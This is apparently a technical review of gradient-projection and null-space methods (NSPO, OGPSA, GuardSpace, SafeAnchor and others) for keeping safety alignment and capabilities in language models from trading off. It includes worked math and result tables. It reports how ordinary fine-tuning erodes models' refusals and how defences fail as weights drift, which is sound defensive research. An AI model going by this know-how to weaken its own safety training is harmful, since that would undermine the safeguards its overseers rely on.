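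The similarity score is the largest of 64 cosines. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest would typically be about 0.04, and it would be higher in the most closely matched of the model's many matrices. The LoRA updates were therefore not much further from perpendicular than random directions would be. One reason may be that a LoRA update takes its input directions from a matrix that usually starts with random values. Random initialization cannot be the whole explanation, because LoRA training on finance and code produced higher similarity and more loss of ability than safety training did.

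Mou and colleagues also differed from Ponkshe and colleagues in comparing a safety update with the original weights, not with the update that useful training would produce. They used the directions a layer reads from its input, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues used the directions a layer writes to its output, assuming the usual layout of weight matrices. Two updates can write to the same output directions and still respond to different prompts, so safety could be more separable on the input side, which Ponkshe and colleagues' projections did not test.

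Activations raise a similar problem. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and useful prompts activate overlapping subspaces, and that two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with mathematics problems. But in Wei and colleagues' study, simple linear classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy using the output of a single attention head, and this was true for more than half of the heads. These findings are compatible because two sets of prompts can use the same 100 directions but differ in their average position along one of them. The subspaces would then overlap completely, but the prompts would still be easy to tell apart.

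Activation steering, which adds or removes a direction in a model's activations as it runs, can likewise change how often the model refuses. Ponkshe and colleagues accept this evidence but argue that it shows control over one fixed model at particular layers, not a stable subspace that is specific to safety and survives further training.

The directions in weight space that affect safety can change as the weights change. Suppose a toy model is safe as long as its two weights satisfy $x^2 + y^2 \leq 1$. At $(1, 0)$, small changes to $x$ affect safety and small changes to $y$ hardly do, while at $(0, 1)$ the reverse is true. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) defines its sensitive subspaces locally, as the directions of highest curvature at the model's current weights. A model could have such a subspace at every point of training without it being the same subspace throughout.

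Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces, so their results do not rule out a nonlinear separation. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) reports that safety directions are mixed with unrelated concepts in a model's ordinary activations but become separable when the activations are passed through a sparse autoencoder. This network re-expresses activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The encoding is usually nonlinear, so its features could separate safety from other concepts even where no projection of the original activations does.

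## Protecting capabilities while training for safety

The alignment tax of safety training can be measured as the fall in a model's score $\Phi$ on tests of general ability:

$$\text{tax} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{after}})$$

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked these scores while training OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, to be helpful and harmless. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. The size of the tax therefore depends on which tests are used and when training stops.

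How much capability a model loses in safety training also depends on the training data. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on short refusals, and its average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model first rewrote the same data in its own words, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, and the average safety score was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% without rewriting. Rewriting helped less on a second safety dataset, where it recovered only 3.4 points of accuracy.

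The next two methods leave the safety data alone and restrict how training may change the weights.

### Updates that leave a layer's outputs unchanged

A linear layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix $W$. Let the columns of a matrix $K$ be the inputs that the layer receives on a set of general tasks, so that its outputs are $WK$. If training changes the weights by $\Delta$, the new outputs are

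$$(W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K$$

They stay the same if $\Delta K = 0$, which means that every row of $\Delta$ is perpendicular to every input. The directions perpendicular to every input form the null space (strictly, the left null space) of $K$.

Suppose a layer takes three numbers as input, and the general tasks produce the inputs $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$. The safety gradient for one row of $W$ is $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$. An ordinary step along this gradient would change the outputs for both inputs. Projecting the gradient onto the null space leaves $(0, 0, 0.1)$, and a step along that changes neither output. It also leaves the output unchanged for any linear combination of the two inputs, such as $(2, -1, 0)$.

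Protecting capabilities this way removes most of the safety gradient. Its squared length falls from 0.46 to 0.01, about 2% of the original, and first-order progress on safety falls in the same proportion. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step lowers the safety loss by about 0.0001 instead of 0.0046.

How much of the safety gradient remains after projection in a real model depends on the safety prompts. In a linear layer, each row of the gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs that those prompts produce. Projection removes the part of each input that can be written as a weighted sum of inputs from general prompts, so training can use only the rest. Ponkshe and colleagues found that activations for harmful and useful prompts overlap, which suggests that little may remain.

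In return, the protection is stronger than a first-order guarantee. If every trained matrix satisfies $\Delta K = 0$ for its own inputs on the sampled text, and no other weights change, the first layer's outputs on that text stay the same. The second layer then receives the same inputs as before, and so on through the network, so the model's predictions on that text do not change, no matter how many training steps it takes.

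### NSPO

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply this idea to GRPO. Their method, NSPO, works as follows:

1. Run 1,000 examples of common-sense tasks, mathematics and code through the starting model. Collect each layer's inputs as the columns of $K$.
2. Compute $KK^\top$ and its eigenvectors. This matrix has the same null space as $K$, because $|vK|^2 = vKK^\top v^\top$ for any row vector $v$, but its size does not grow with the number of tokens.
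3. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are at most 0.0005 as the columns of $\hat U$, and set $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$.
4. At each training step, compute the gradient $G$ of the GRPO loss on safety prompts, and use $GP$ as the update direction.

NSPO also drops the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. Niu and colleagues argue that the penalty pulls the policy back towards a less safe model, and that the projection prevents over-optimisation better. On Llama3-8B, an NSPO step took 85 seconds, compared with 108 for GRPO with the penalty.

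They prove that projection cannot turn a safety step into a harmful one. Because $P$ is symmetric and $P^2 = P$, a small step changes the safety loss by about

$$-\eta\,\langle G, GP\rangle = -\eta\,|GP|^2 \leq 0$$

where $\langle G, GP\rangle$ is the inner product of the two matrices, entry by entry. The proof guarantees no minimum amount of progress. If the whole gradient lies outside the null space, $GP$ is zero and the model learns nothing.

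#### Results on Llama and Qwen

Niu and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on about 11,000 safety prompts, with rewards from another model, Llama Guard 4. The table gives plain averages of their results on seven safety tests and seven general ones. BFPO is a preference-training method that uses both safety and general data.

| Training | Llama: harmful responses | Llama: general score | Qwen: harmful responses | Qwen: general score |
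|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.7% | 43.6 | 10.7% | 58.9 |
| DPO on safety labels | 4.3% | 38.9 | 11.3% | 58.5 |
| BFPO | 6.7% | 44.2 | 8.0% | 59.1 |
| NSPO | 3.1% | 43.0 | 3.2% | 59.1 |

NSPO had the lowest average rate of harmful responses and lost little or no general ability. Much of the safety gain came from one test, SORRY-Bench, where harmful responses fell from 34% to 17% for Llama and from 42% to 20% for Qwen. The largest loss of ability was in Llama's instruction-following score, which fell from 96.2% to 93.2%.

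These methods differ in much more than the projection, so a comparison of three versions of GRPO is more informative. GRPO without the KL penalty made the models safe but considerably less able. Adding the penalty preserved their ability but left them much less safe. NSPO did well on both. This is good evidence that projection works better than the penalty at the strength tested, though the paper gives that strength as 0.1 in the main text and 0.001 in an appendix. Niu and colleagues did not test GRPO with general prompts mixed in.

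#### What the threshold protects

The exact null space is usually empty, apart from the zero vector. A layer in Llama3-8B typically takes 4,096 numbers as input, and 1,000 examples contain many more tokens than that. If their inputs vary in every direction, no change to the weights can leave all the outputs as they were. NSPO therefore also keeps directions along which the inputs are small but not zero. If $\tau$ is the threshold on the eigenvalues, any change $\Delta$ within the kept directions satisfies

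$$|\Delta K|^2 \leq \tau\,|\Delta|^2$$

The threshold $\tau$ can determine whether NSPO trains a row at all. Adding the input $(0, 0, 0.02)$ to the three-dimensional example makes the eigenvalues of $KK^\top$ 1, 1 and 0.0004. The exact null space then contains only the zero vector, but the third eigenvalue is below NSPO's threshold of 0.0005, so training continues along the third direction and slightly changes the output for the new input. If that input were $(0, 0, 0.03)$ instead, the third eigenvalue would be 0.0009 and NSPO could not train this row. Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth (2026), in *Learning in the Null Space*, similarly build their null space from small singular values and describe it as approximate.

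The threshold therefore sets a trade-off between safety and ability, much as the weights do in a weighted sum. In Niu and colleagues' tests, a lower threshold preserved more ability and made the models less safe. Increasing the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples had the same effect. One reason is that each added token can raise the eigenvalues of $KK^\top$ but never lower them, so fewer directions stay below a fixed threshold.

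Inputs unlike the sample get no such protection. In the example, the projected update changes the output for $(0, 0, 1)$ as much as the original gradient would have. Niu and colleagues found that sampling from a single domain preserved less ability than sampling from all three. Safety training may be especially likely to change the model's answers to harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, because these questions are more like the safety prompts than ordinary mathematics and code are. None of the seven general tests measures over-refusal, so NSPO could have made it worse without affecting these scores.

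Adam can undo this protection, as it can with the earlier update rules. If the general inputs all lie along $(2, 1)$, a step along the projected gradient $(1, -2)$ leaves the outputs on those inputs unchanged, but Adam's first step would follow $(1, -1)$ and change them.

### OGPSA

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, treat safety training as one stage in a sequence, in which each stage can make a model forget what it learned earlier. Their method, OGPSA (orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment), protects the losses on a few general datasets instead of the outputs of every layer:

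1. Choose 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each set. Convert the two gradients into perpendicular unit vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$ that span the same plane.
3. Remove the part of the safety gradient $g_s$ that lies in this plane:

$$d = g_s - (g_s \cdot u_1)\,u_1 - (g_s \cdot u_2)\,u_2$$

4. Update along $d$. Recompute the reference gradients every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning and every 5 steps in DPO.

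With the toy helpfulness gradient as the only reference, OGPSA turns the safety gradient into $(0, 1)$, just as PCGrad does. If the safety gradient were $(1, 1)$, PCGrad would leave it unchanged, but OGPSA would still reduce it to $(0, 1)$, even though the original step would have improved helpfulness.

OGPSA's step improves safety faster than any other step of the same length that leaves the reference losses unchanged to first order. If a unit vector $v$ is perpendicular to $u_1$ and $u_2$, the part of $g_s$ in their plane contributes nothing to $g_s \cdot v$. The rate of safety improvement along $v$ is therefore $d \cdot v$, which is largest when $v$ points along $d$.

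OGPSA usually removes much less of the safety gradient than a null-space projection does, because it projects out only two directions out of billions. If the safety gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with each of them, it keeps 98% of its squared length. When so little is removed, it is less obvious why the method should have a large effect. Sun and colleagues leave measurements of gradient conflict to future work, so their results do not show how much of the gradient the projection removed.

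#### Results and the weight of one test

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on 10,000 safety examples, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. They also tried mixing in 10,000 general examples, and averaging the weights from before and after training, which Lin and colleagues had found gave the best trade-off between reward and ability. The table shows their average results on four safety tests and six tests of general ability.

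| Method | Qwen: safety | Qwen: general | Llama: safety | Llama: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.8 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| Safety training alone | 88.4 | 51.8 | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| With weight averaging | 77.6 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 48.2 |
| With general data | 73.7 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 48.0 |
| With OGPSA | 87.8 | 55.0 | 80.0 | 47.9 |

OGPSA kept almost all of the safety gain on Qwen and all of it on Llama. It recovered about three-fifths of the lost general score on Qwen and three-quarters on Llama.

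The paper's headline measure, the average percentage change across tests, makes the benefit look larger. OGPSA raises this average from 34.0 to 42.7 on Qwen and from 19.7 to 33.0 on Llama. Most of the gain comes from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which Qwen and Llama initially scored only 3.3% and 1.9%. After training, Qwen scored 3.0% with OGPSA instead of 0.5% without it, which accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points gained. On Llama, SimpleQA contributes 15.8 points, more than the whole gain of 13.2.

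The reference directions went out of date quickly. In DPO on Qwen, OGPSA raised the SimpleQA score from 1.6% to 3.4% when it recomputed the directions every 5 steps, but when it computed them only once, the score was 1.5%, no better than without the projection.

The first-order argument explains two other results less well. With only 200 school mathematics problems as reference data, the SimpleQA score after supervised fine-tuning was 3.4%, almost the same as with the usual two reference sets. The method may therefore protect more than the abilities in the reference data. In DPO on Qwen, OGPSA also raised the average safety score from 72.6 to 78.9. Removing part of a gradient cannot increase first-order progress on the safety loss, so the improvement must have another source, such as regularisation.

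Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is local and covers only the chosen reference losses, and that their method depends on diverse reference data and requires extra computation. They call for baselines with matched compute, stronger adaptive attacks and tests on larger models.

### Protecting outputs or protecting gradients

An average loss can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose two mathematics problems have gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Their average is $(1, 0)$, so OGPSA allows a step along $(0, 1)$. That step makes the model better at the first problem and worse at the second. An exact null-space constraint would leave the predictions on both unchanged but would also prevent harmless changes, such as rewording a correct answer.

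Exact output protection stays valid because the layer inputs on the sampled text do not change. With NSPO's approximate null space, small changes can build up over many steps. OGPSA has to keep recomputing its gradients, and curvature can raise the reference losses even between recomputations.

In Sun and colleagues' one direct comparison, the two kinds of protection performed similarly. GPM, an older continual-learning method, projects gradients away from the main directions of earlier layer inputs, much as NSPO does. After supervised fine-tuning of Qwen, GPM averaged 83.6 on safety and 54.5 on general ability, while OGPSA averaged 83.1 and 55.7. Without either, the scores were 85.4 and 53.7. SimpleQA accounts for about a third of OGPSA's lead over GPM in general ability.

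### Mixing general data into safety training

A simpler option, often called replay, is to keep training on general data alongside the safety data. Both projection methods also need general data, but they use it only to decide which directions to avoid. Replay adds a gradient that can restore an ability after the model has begun to lose it. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes using replay when fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from Nvidia. The training mixture included some of the model's original training data and new text the model had generated.

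In Sun and colleagues' experiments, mixing in general data preserved about as much ability as OGPSA did but lost much of the safety gain. This was a weak version of replay. The general examples were long, raising the number of input tokens in supervised fine-tuning from 4.0 million to 25.2 million. If the loss averages over tokens, the safety data had only about a sixth of the weight. A different mixing ratio might have preserved more of the safety gain. Training on the mixture took 4 hours 5 minutes, compared with 2 hours 56 minutes for OGPSA and 1 hour 49 minutes for safety training alone.

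The general answers also came from a dataset, not from the model being trained. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) tested how much this matters when models learn new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores on five general tests by an average of 28.1 points. Penalising the model for moving away from its original predictions on its own earlier answers to general instructions reduced the decline to 2.4 points. In a version that trained on the answers as ordinary text, the decline was 3.1 points with the model's own answers and 7.5 with the dataset's.

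Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found a similar pattern when teaching a small Llama model to write code for hardware design. Training on another model's pretraining data as ordinary text increased forgetting, but using the same data only to keep the model's predictions close to its original ones almost eliminated it. Like NSPO, this approach protects the model's outputs on a sample of text, but it does so by adding a penalty to the loss, so training can still change those outputs if doing so improves the new task enough.

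Replay has worked less well in other studies. Lin and colleagues replayed up to four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data, but weight averaging still did better on two of three tests. They suggest the replayed sample was too small, at about 0.01% of the pretraining data. *Beyond Retention* (2026) reports that aggressive replay helped with general language tasks but seriously damaged code generation.

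A fair test would replay the model's own answers during safety training, try several mixing ratios, and give projection the same compute. The closest so far comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, who combined projection with general data in GRPO. Their projection is one-sided, like CORD's, with reasoning as the protected objective. On a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, they removed each component in turn:

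| Training | Mathematics | Code | Safety of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 93.1% | 33.7% | 78.0 |
| Without projection | 90.6% | 32.5% | 68.7 |
| Without general data | 90.6% | 30.1% | 61.9 |

Removing either the projection or the general data lowered all three scores, and removing the general data lowered each by at least as much. The projection needs a gradient from general data, so the last run may have lost both. The differences in ability are also small. The code scores are consistent with a test of 166 problems, in which case the first two rows differ by only two problems.

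SAVeR² also selects the general examples whose gradients conflict least with safety, so that projection removes less of the safety gradient. The abilities most at risk therefore have the least influence on what the projection protects. Even with both components, the model's code score was six points below its starting level of 39.8%, although the method guarantees, to first order, no harm to the reasoning objective.

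## Protecting safety while training for new tasks

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model can weaken its refusals, even if the new data is harmless. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained all the weights of Llama 3.1-8B on 100 ordinary instructions. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe response rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the share was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. The full fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on MMLU from 69% to 55%, so gentler training might have damaged safety less too.

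Gradient conflict explains only part of the loss of safety. Guo, Chen and colleagues ranked the instructions by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful examples, then trained on the 100 that matched least. Attacks still succeeded 52.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% after training on random instructions. However, the ranking appears to use gradients at the starting weights, and examples that look harmless there may become harmful as the weights change.

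### Projecting onto the alignment difference

*Safe LoRA* (2024) introduced an early defence that needs no data or extra training. For each layer, the method subtracts the weights of an unaligned model, usually the base model, from those of the aligned one. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, it projects the layer's update onto the subspace defined by this difference. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), the method applies the projection only if the similarity between the original and projected updates is below a threshold.

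Suppose the difference points along $(1, 1)$ and the task update is $(3, 1)$. The projection is $(2, 2)$, and its cosine similarity with the original update is 0.89. The method would replace the update with a threshold of 0.95 but keep it with a threshold of 0.8.

A projection ignores sign, which is a weakness here. The update $(-1, -1)$ moves the model straight back towards its unaligned version, but it lies entirely in the subspace, so the method would keep it. The subspace may not be specific to safety either, because Ponkshe and colleagues found that subspaces that amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour.

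Later methods soften the projection. *CSULoRA* (2026) keeps the part of an update that lies inside the subspace and shrinks the rest instead of deleting it. AsFT penalizes the part of each update perpendicular to the alignment difference during training.

### GuardSpace

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GuardSpace, a method that directly protects a model's responses to harmful prompts. GuardSpace runs 520 harmful prompts through the aligned model and collects each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$. It uses $C = XX^\top$ to choose the adapters' starting values, and the same kind of matrix to restrict what the adapters can change.

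LoRA normally starts with adapters that add nothing to the model. GuardSpace instead starts them from the part of the existing weights that matters least for harmful prompts. It applies singular value decomposition to the layer's weights multiplied by $C$:

$$WC = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad W = U\Sigma V^\top C^{-1}$$

The 128 components with the smallest singular values become the trainable matrices $B$ and $A$, and the others stay frozen.

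For example, a layer might have $W = \mathrm{diag}(1, 2)$ and harmful prompts might have $C = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$, so the prompts mostly use the first input. The smaller singular value of $W$ is 1, on the first input, but $WC$ has singular values of 100 on the first input and 2 on the second. GuardSpace therefore freezes the first component and trains the second.

The second part is a projector $P$ onto the directions in which harmful prompts produce no input, so that $PX = 0$. If $B_0$ and $A_0$ are the adapters' starting values, the layer computes

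$$(W' + BAP)X, \qquad W' = W - B_0A_0P$$

At the start, the layer's output equals $WX$. On the sampled harmful prompts, it stays equal to $WX$ however $B$ and $A$ change, because $P$ removes those inputs. NSPO uses the same null-space protection, but for general tasks instead of harmful prompts.

If $X$ contains only prompts, the guarantee covers only the first token of the response, because later tokens produce new inputs. The paper also describes $P$ as using only directions whose eigenvalues are exactly zero. As with NSPO, there may be none, so in practice the projector may have to include directions with small eigenvalues.

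#### Harmfulness and accuracy

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on 1,000 examples at a time, 10% of them harmful. The tasks were classifying sentiment, classifying news and solving school mathematics problems.

| Method | Harmful responses, average | Task accuracy, average | Harmful responses, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.4% | 35.8% | 2.4% | 13.8% |
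| LoRA | 40.5% | 67.5% | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 17.6% | 64.7% | 36.0% | 23.6% |
| SafeInstr | 14.5% | 65.7% | 17.6% | 19.3% |
| AsFT | 8.1% | 67.9% | 14.4% | 26.0% |
| GuardSpace | 2.4% | 69.8% | 3.6% | 28.0% |

GuardSpace's safety advantage is large, and it held when 20% of the mathematics data was harmful. In that test, GuardSpace produced 2.4% harmful responses, while AsFT produced 20.8%. When the mathematics data was harmless, even LoRA produced only 8.8% harmful responses, compared with 2.8% for GuardSpace and 2.4% for AsFT.

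GuardSpace's accuracy advantage over LoRA is less certain because its adapters had rank 128, while the LoRA baseline's had rank 8 and covered only two of the attention matrices in each layer. On Gemma-2-9B, 2.8% of responses were harmful after training with GuardSpace, compared with 50% with LoRA, but GuardSpace's mathematics accuracy was 70.2%, down from 77.2% before fine-tuning.

#### What each part contributes

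Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Llama 2-7B with the mathematics data:

| Version | Harmful responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Initialisation only | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Projector only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Both | 3.6% | 28.0% |

Nearly all of the safety comes from the projector $P$. The initialisation mostly affects accuracy and gives little protection on its own, because the adapters can still counteract the frozen safety-relevant components. Without $P$, the total change to the layer is $BA - B_0A_0$, and training can make this change act on inputs that harmful prompts use.

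The share of harmful responses also depended on the number of prompts used to build the projector. It was 24.8% with 120 prompts and levelled off at 4–6% beyond about 220.

### The alignment-collapse theory

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that a defence based on directions measured at the start of training will fail as the weights move. It identifies those directions with Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to its weights:

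$$F = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\bigr]$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ is an average over safety prompts $x$ and the model's own responses $y$. If the weights change by $\Delta\theta$, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$. With $F = \mathrm{diag}(0, 100)$, changing the second weight by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.5, while changing the first has no effect to second order.

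The theory assumes that the aligned model already responds ideally to safety prompts. The safety loss is then at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so this gradient cannot conflict with any task gradient at the start. After the weights change by $\Delta\theta$, the safety loss is the quadratic expression above, plus an error of order $|\Delta\theta|^3$.

Let $g$ be the task gradient and $H$ its matrix of derivatives, the Hessian. Let $P_M$ project onto the space $M$ spanned by the top $k$ eigenvectors of $F$. The paper's alignment instability condition has three parts, all at the starting weights:

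1. *Few sensitive directions.* The top $k$ eigenvalues of $F$ are each at least $\lambda$, and the others add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. *A start at right angles.* The task gradient has almost no part in the sensitive space, so $|P_M\, g| \leq \varepsilon$.
3. *Curvature coupling.* As training follows the task gradient, that gradient turns towards the sensitive space, with $|F^{1/2} P_M H g| \geq \gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

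#### From curvature to the fourth power

The derivation treats training as a smooth path that follows $-g$. After time $t$, roughly the number of steps times the learning rate, the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2} H g + O(t^3)$$

By the second condition, the first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions. By the third, the second term does contribute, so

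$$\bigl|F^{1/2} P_M\,(\theta(t) - \theta(0))\bigr| \geq \frac{\gamma}{2} t^2 - \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\varepsilon\, t - O(t^3)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F$. Squaring the leading term and halving it gives a safety loss of about $\gamma^2 t^4 / 8$. The paper's formula has an extra factor of $\lambda$, although its definition of $\gamma$ already includes the sensitivity through $F^{1/2}$.

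A toy model has weights $x$ and $y$, both starting at 0. The task loss is $-x - xy$ and the safety loss is $50y^2$. The first task gradient is $(-1, 0)$, at right angles to the sensitive direction $(0, 1)$. Training on the task loss raises $x$, which gives the task gradient a component along $y$. After time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is about $t^2/2$, so the safety loss is about $12.5t^4$. Doubling $t$ from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore raises the safety loss about sixteenfold, from 0.00125 to 0.02.

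If the task gradient had pointed along $y$ from the start, with length 1, the safety loss would have been 0.5 and then 2. Damage that grows with the fourth power is therefore much smaller early on than the damage from a task gradient that directly affects safety, but it steepens later.

#### A gap in the proof

The error of order $|\Delta\theta|^3$ becomes order $t^3$ along the path. For small $t$, this error is larger than $t^4$, so the proof does not establish the law in early training, where the paper applies it.

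Changing the toy model's safety loss to $50(y - x^2/2)^2$ shows how the law can fail. The Fisher information, task gradient and coupling at the starting weights are unchanged, but the safety loss is now lowest along a curve that training happens to follow closely. At $t = 0.2$ the safety loss is about 0.000002 instead of 0.02. An appendix to the paper allows the sensitive directions to rotate, provided the coupling is stronger than the rotation. This condition rules out the counterexample, but the $t^3$ error remains.

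#### The experiments

The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2-3B. The first experiment compressed the gradients from 100 safe responses to 4,096 numbers each, used them to estimate Fisher information, and found that a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Some of this concentration is inevitable, because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. The rapid decline among the largest eigenvalues is better evidence for the first condition.

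The second experiment used $\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$ to score the whole weight change from fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning, scores were generally higher for harmful data and for bad medical or financial advice than for benign data. However, a set of ordinary instructions selected for their similarity to harmful data made the models less safe without a clearly higher score. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness.

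Neither experiment tracked safety loss over time or measured the curvature coupling, which the paper says would take too much computation. Plotting the logarithm of the safety loss against the logarithm of training time would test the law, which predicts a slope of 4. The paper also calls degradation inevitable when its condition holds, but Llama's harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.11 before LoRA training on dialogue summaries or mathematics and 1.10 after.

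### Whether a fixed projection can hold

The theorem describes training without projection. If a method removes the sensitive part of every update, the weights never move along the original sensitive directions, however curved the task loss is. A fixed projection can still fail if the sensitive directions change. The table gives the toy model's safety loss at $t = 0.2$ for both versions of the loss.

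| Training | Safety loss $50y^2$ | Safety loss $50(y - x^2/2)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.02 | 0.000002 |
| Projection fixed at the start | 0 | 0.02 |
| Projection recomputed once, at $t = 0.1$ | 0 | 0.005 |

The fixed projection keeps $y$ at 0. This is ideal for the first loss, but with the second, the safest value of $y$ rises as $x$ grows, so the model gradually moves away from that value. Recomputing the sensitive direction halfway reduces the total damage but does not undo the damage from the first half.

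The paper also criticises GuardSpace, but the curvature objection is weaker there because exact protection of a layer's outputs does not wear off as the weights move. Risks remain if the protection is only approximate or if harmful prompts differ from those in the sample. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, attack success stayed near its minimum for eight epochs with the projector, but exceeded 20% after six or seven epochs without it.

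Some evidence suggests that safety sensitivity changes quickly. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that the largest Fisher eigenvalue for refusals rose 11.2-fold in one matrix of the final layer after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, while the one for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. But they computed the refusal eigenvalue from the gradients of refusals, which tend to grow as a model becomes less likely to refuse, so the rise may be a result of lost safety rather than its cause.

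#### A fixed basis in 2026

Several recent methods still compute their safety directions once. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) combines a fixed projection with a constraint on activations, and *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) uses a fixed subspace for guard models, which classify text as harmful or benign.

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) presents WSR-Tune, which rewrites each weight matrix in coordinates based on the layer's inputs for harmful prompts and refusals, then freezes the 10% of coefficients to which the safety loss is most sensitive. After Llama 2-7B was trained on school mathematics, the average success rate across four kinds of attack was 20.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, 9.2% with freezing in the original coordinates, and 6.9% with WSR-Tune. Accuracy was 41.2%, 40.4% and 39.0% respectively.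 Most of the protection therefore came from freezing coefficients, while the new coordinates made the model slightly safer and slightly less accurate.

Freezing only 1% of the coefficients gave an attack success rate of 6.8%, about as good as freezing 10%. The rotated coordinates might therefore help apart from the freezing, since Adam takes different steps in them even when nothing is frozen. Kim and colleagues also chose learning rates separately for each method. A run in the rotated coordinates with nothing frozen and the same learning rate would help separate these effects.

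### Recomputing the safety subspace

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, recompute the subspace between tasks. Their method works on LoRA adapters as a model trains on one domain after another:

1. Estimate the Fisher information of each layer's adapter from 500 safety examples. Keep the eigenvectors that account for 90% of the total, about eight per layer.
2. During training, remove most or all of the task gradient's part in this subspace, with a stricter projection in layers that matter more for safety. Add a penalty for changing predictions on safety prompts.
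3. After each domain, compute a new subspace and merge it with the old one.
4. Test the model on 200 harmful prompts. If the safety score has fallen by more than 5%, train briefly on a mixture of safety and domain data.

Llama 2-7B was trained on medicine, law and code in turn, with 5,000 examples of each. The safety score averages results for refusals, truthfulness and social bias.

| Method | Safety | Domain performance |
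|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Standard LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor, subspace computed once | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Recomputing the subspace during training improved safety by 5.1 points without reducing domain performance. The version with a fixed subspace still preserved far more safety than standard LoRA, so a subspace computed at the start of training does not quickly become useless. Some of that protection came from the penalty and the repair step, which both versions use.

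The sensitive directions rotated during training. Their average cosine with the original directions, which would be 0.006 for random subspaces, was 0.91 after the first domain and 0.82 after the third, an angle of about 35°. A projection fixed at the start would therefore still remove about two-thirds of the squared length of a gradient along one of the directions found after the third domain.

Some of the gain from recomputing the subspace may come from how the adapter was initialized rather than from curvature. If the first subspace was computed on a new adapter, one matrix in each pair was still zero, so the other matrix had no gradient and the subspace could not protect it. Recomputing the subspace later would correct this even if no direction had rotated.

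SafeAnchor also does not recompute its subspaces within a domain, so it uses each one for about 940 steps. Safety still fell by about 2 points per domain, to 81.6 after five. Sun and colleagues refresh their reference directions every 5 to 30 steps, but they do so to protect general abilities during safety training. A more direct test of whether recomputing solves the problem would be to refresh safety directions on that schedule during task training and vary the interval.

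### Models and data in the tests

The tests cover small and medium-sized open models. GuardSpace's main results come from fine-tuning models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA on small training sets that usually included harmful examples. Kim and colleagues tested full fine-tuning on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, mostly with harmless mathematics data, and also adapted WSR-Tune to LoRA. The SafeAnchor tests used two 7-billion-parameter models and trained adapters only in the attention layers.

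Results for the same baseline also vary widely between studies. AsFT beat LoRA on school mathematics in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but in Kim and colleagues' tests it scored only 19.7%, while full fine-tuning scored 41.2%.

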